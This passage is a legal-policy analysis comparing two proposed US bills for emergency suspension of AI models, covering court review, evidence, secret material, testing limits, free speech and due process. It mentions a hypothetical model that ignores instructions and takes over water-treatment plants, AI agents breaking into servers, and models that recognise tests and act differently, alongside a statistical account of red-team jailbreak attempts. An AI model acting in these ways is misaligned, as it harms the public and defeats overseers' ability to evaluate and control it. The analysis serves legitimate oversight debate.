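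The bill preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore argue at once that Congress may not postpone court review for so long. It is less clear whether a developer could also argue at once that a particular order punished it for criticising the President. Courts tend to read restrictions on court review narrowly. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to assume that Congress had barred courts from hearing constitutional claims when it had not clearly said so. A court might therefore hear a retaliation claim despite the bill's wording.

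The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force meanwhile. A judge can usually pause a government action if the challenger will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm while waiting. The FRONTIER Act lets the court suspend a final order "only if" it determines that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, this would prevent the judge from pausing the order merely because the developer will probably win.

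#### Exclusivity

Section 8's exclusivity clause would let a developer sue immediately if officials used any other law to restrict its model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would therefore reach a judge sooner if the President improvised an order under another law than if the Secretary followed section 8.

Officials might try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic mentioned foreign military-intelligence users, while Sacks publicly defended the order by citing a bypass. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could have argued that the bypass was a substantial part of the real reason. It would have needed evidence of what officials were thinking, which courts are often reluctant to make the government produce.

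Congress has considerable power to bind the President in this way. In the steel seizure case of 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Jackson explained in an influential concurrence that presidential power is weakest when the President acts against the will of Congress. A President facing an attack already under way would still claim some constitutional authority to respond, and the clause can't settle how far that authority extends.

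### The Kill Switch Act's appeal

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider. The U.S. House text gives the Secretary five days to answer and treats silence as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it. The bill doesn't make the company wait for a final order or seek reconsideration first. If the company does seek reconsideration, the court would probably consider its case premature until the five days are over, because the D.C. Circuit generally won't review a decision that the same party has asked the agency to change.

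This gives the company faster access to judges, but the judges would have less to examine. The bill doesn't require a hearing, a written explanation to the company or access to the Secretary's evidence, and it doesn't say who bears the burden of proof. It also doesn't set a standard of review, so the court would probably ask whether the order was arbitrary. An appeals court works from documents and doesn't normally hear witnesses. If the documents were inadequate, it could send the order back for a better explanation, with or without suspending the order in the meantime.

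The order also has no expiry date. If the danger disappears four months later, the 60-day deadline will have passed. The company could ask the Secretary to lift the order and sue over a refusal, but the Secretary would have no deadline for answering.

### One order, two calendars

Suppose both bills are law, and a model used by a logistics company ignores its instructions and takes control of several water-treatment plants. On Monday 1 March 2027, each Secretary orders the developer, without notice, to suspend the model. In the table, everyone takes the maximum time allowed, and the Secretary acting under the FRONTIER Act issues a final order on the last day before the provisional order lapses.

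| Date | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Suspension begins; no ordinary court review | Suspension begins; the developer can go to the D.C. Circuit |
| 3 March | | Last day to ask the Secretary to reconsider |
| 8 March | | Silence becomes a refusal |
| 11 March | Last day to request a hearing | |
| 10 April | Last day for the hearing decision | |
| 14 April | The Secretary issues a final order; the developer can sue | |
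| 24 April | Last day for the court to set a schedule, if the developer sued on 14 April | |
| 30 April | | Last day to petition the D.C. Circuit |
| 13 July | Final order lapses unless renewed | Order still in force |

The developer would first reach a judge after 44 days under the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would let it reach one on the first day, or after a week if it seeks reconsideration.

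The developer could shorten the first wait by requesting a hearing on 1 March. The decision would then be due by 31 March, and the provisional order would lapse on 7 April unless the Secretary had replaced it. The developer might get to court even sooner by not requesting a hearing, because the Secretary could issue a final order as early as 12 March. But the Secretary could also wait until April. Without a hearing, the developer would give up its right to see the evidence, and a judge might refuse to consider arguments the developer could have made there.

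### How the government gets its evidence

The developer has the usage logs, the results of its own tests and the people who understand them. It also chooses what to test. A developer that expects the government to use its test results against it may avoid testing for some dangers or describe its results vaguely.

Prompt reporting would help. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the sponsors' June draft, and approves of the change. The Kill Switch Act allows 15 days after the company learns of an incident. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had until 23 July under the FRONTIER Act and until 4 August under the Kill Switch Act, though it disclosed the attack sooner without either law.

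The FRONTIER Act also gives the Commerce Department access to auditors' full reports and supporting materials. The department can require a new assessment at any time, and an auditor who discovers that an earlier favourable report is no longer valid must report this within seven days. But these duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The emergency power covers much smaller companies, so the Secretary may have no audit to consult for them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

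Section 8 has no subpoena power of its own. The Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary compel testimony and documents, and it requires an audit, inspection or similar check of whether the company has obeyed an order. Investigators acting under the Act could obtain better evidence than the Commerce Department, but the bill does not require them to show it to the company.

One FRONTIER Act rule could discourage good evidence. The Secretary must apply any published methods for assessing a danger before making a full finding, but has no such duty if the Secretary hasn't published any. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

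#### Secret evidence

At a FRONTIER Act hearing, the developer must receive "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no stated exception for classified material. If an informant told an intelligence agency that a hostile government was using a model, the Secretary would have to show the developer that report or leave it out of the case. Leaving it out would protect the informant but could make a sound order look baseless.

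British courts sometimes let security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, see secret evidence on behalf of a party that can't see it. The advocate generally can't discuss the evidence with that party, who may be the only one able to spot a mistake. The UK Supreme Court held a secret session in *Bank Mellat* at the government's request, and the judges later said the secret material could not have affected their reasoning. American courts should be cautious when officials claim their best evidence is secret.

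### What tests can establish within days

Officials can learn some things about a model quickly. Comparing Fable with rival models in June, for example, might have taken a day or two. Investigating a past incident can also be quick if the company cooperates. In August, the outside investigators needed only six days at OpenAI to reconstruct much of what its agents had done, though OpenAI already knew which records mattered.

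A thorough review takes longer. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill, introduced on 10 November, that would give the National Security Agency 30 days to test a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. President Trump's executive order of 2 June included plans for voluntary government access of up to 30 days. A 30-day review would fit inside a 45-day provisional order if it began almost at once, but an extended one would not. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the House bill, thinks outside testing organisations don't have the capacity or security clearances to replace government reviewers.

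Short tests are much better at proving that a model is dangerous than at proving that it is safe. A model that can repeatedly complete a dangerous task has that ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or tools.

Numbers make this clearer. Suppose testers try to get past a model's safeguards 300 times and never succeed. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures is

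(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

At *p* = 0.5%, this comes to about 22 per cent, so the clean result could easily be luck. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts at the same success rate would have a 99 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Testers need about 600 attempts without a success to rule out a rate of 0.5 per cent with the usual 95 per cent confidence, and even that result covers only the methods they tried.

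Testing a model's own behaviour is even harder, because some recent models can often recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. Nat Purser, a policy director at the institute that wants universal audits, told AP that it was "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

The burden of proof has a large effect on the outcome. A developer that had to prove its model safe would almost always fail, at least within 45 days, and the government would often fail if it had to prove that a disaster was likely. A reasonable division would require the government to produce concrete evidence of a dangerous ability or incident. The developer would then have to produce its logs and safeguard tests, and the Secretary could assume that anything it withheld would count against it.

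### Does restricting a model restrict speech?

How closely a court examines an order may depend on whether the First Amendment applies. If an order only regulates business, the government normally needs just a rational reason for it. If it restricts speech, the court may apply intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok v. Garland*, or strict scrutiny.

Developers have a plausible argument that their models are protected as speech. A chatbot produces words, users have a right to receive information, and the company decides what the model's output should and shouldn't include. Federal appeals courts have also held that computer code can be speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Model weights are a weaker example, since nobody can learn what the developer thinks by reading billions of numbers.

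Judges haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In a 2025 case about a teenager who killed himself after using a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that it was.

The government's best argument is that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at what the program did. An order to stop an AI agent from breaking into servers is similarly aimed at conduct, and most of what happens when a company trains a model is also conduct. An order to stop a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen comes much closer to banning speech because of its content.

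The government could find it easier to defend suspending a whole model than blocking only its answers about pathogens, even though suspension is harsher. An order blocking only those answers singles out a subject, which usually leads to strict scrutiny, while a suspension affects every subject equally and might get the more lenient test. A court could avoid this result by asking why the government acted. If the Secretary suspended the whole model because of its answers about pathogens, the reason still concerns content.

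An order that stops speech before anyone has heard it is a *prior restraint*, which American courts allow only in exceptional cases. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. But in 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on it.

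The FRONTIER Act's timetable would be hard to defend if courts applied the rules for film censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor must bear the burden of proof and must either go to court promptly or let the film be shown. While a provisional order was in force, the Secretary would not have to go to court or bear the burden of proof there. The government could answer that an AI system, unlike a film, could attack a water plant. That argument is strong for an AI agent but weaker for a chatbot that only answers questions.

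### When the hearing comes after the order

The Constitution's due process clause generally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes its property, with an exception for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court ruled that health inspectors did not need to hold a hearing before seizing and destroying poultry they thought was rotten. The owner could sue afterwards and recover its losses if the poultry had been sound.

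Modern courts weigh three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): how much the person stands to lose, how far extra procedure would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much it would burden the government. Even a day's delay could do too much harm if a model is helping someone attack a power grid. But when a provisional order rests on a three-week-old test report, an hour's call with the developer's engineers would add very little burden and might expose a serious mistake.

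The later hearing also has to be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after finding a drug in his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but ruled for him because nothing ensured a prompt one afterwards. In 1988 the Court allowed the government up to 90 days to decide the case of a suspended bank official, partly because a grand jury had already indicted him. A developer under a provisional order waits at most 40 days for a decision, but nobody outside the Commerce Department will have looked at the evidence.

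The Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable because it doesn't guarantee a hearing and lets the Secretary's silence count as an answer. Courts might require some of the missing protections. For example, President Obama had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its interest in wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it, even though the case involved national security.

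### Fast orders and early judges

The case for keeping judges out at first is that a judge could wrongly allow the release of dangerous model weights, and nobody could then contain the danger or get the weights back, even if an appeal succeeded a week later. Judges rarely know how to assess a model, and the developer's engineers will know more than the government's lawyers.

Supporters of early review can answer that judges already handle emergencies and can leave an order in force while they read the evidence. Anthropic got an injunction 17 days after it sued over its exclusion from the military's supply chain. Under the FRONTIER Act, it might still have been waiting for its first hearing decision. The risk of an irreversible mistake is also a poor reason to delay review of an order against a model already on the market, since the government can suspend the model again.

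The argument for early review is strongest when an official acts in bad faith. A Secretary who wanted to punish a developer could use a provisional order to close its business for 45 days, then let the order lapse. The hearing would offer little protection if the Secretary chose a loyal hearing officer. Defenders of the bill could reply that committees of Congress would see the order within three days, and that the Secretary would find it hard to issue another without new facts. Those limits might deter a second abuse, but they would do little for customers who had already left.

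Judges would probably defer to the Secretary on technical questions, so a more practical objection is that early review would achieve little. But judges could still catch an order that named the wrong model, relied on a mistake about how the model works, or lacked the written explanation for skipping notice. Officials might also check an order more carefully if they expected to defend it in court within a week.

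American pesticide law shows that early court review needn't make an emergency power ineffective. A manufacturer can challenge an emergency suspension in a district court immediately, before the agency's own hearing. In *Dow Chemical v. Blum*, the judge ruled on such a challenge within two months and left the suspension in place.

Congress could adapt that approach by letting a developer go to court seven days after a provisional order. The order would remain in force while the judge decides whether adequate evidence supports it. For unreleased weights, Congress could bar the judge from lifting the order until the government has had time to appeal. The Secretary could still act within hours, but would have to start gathering the evidence on the first day.
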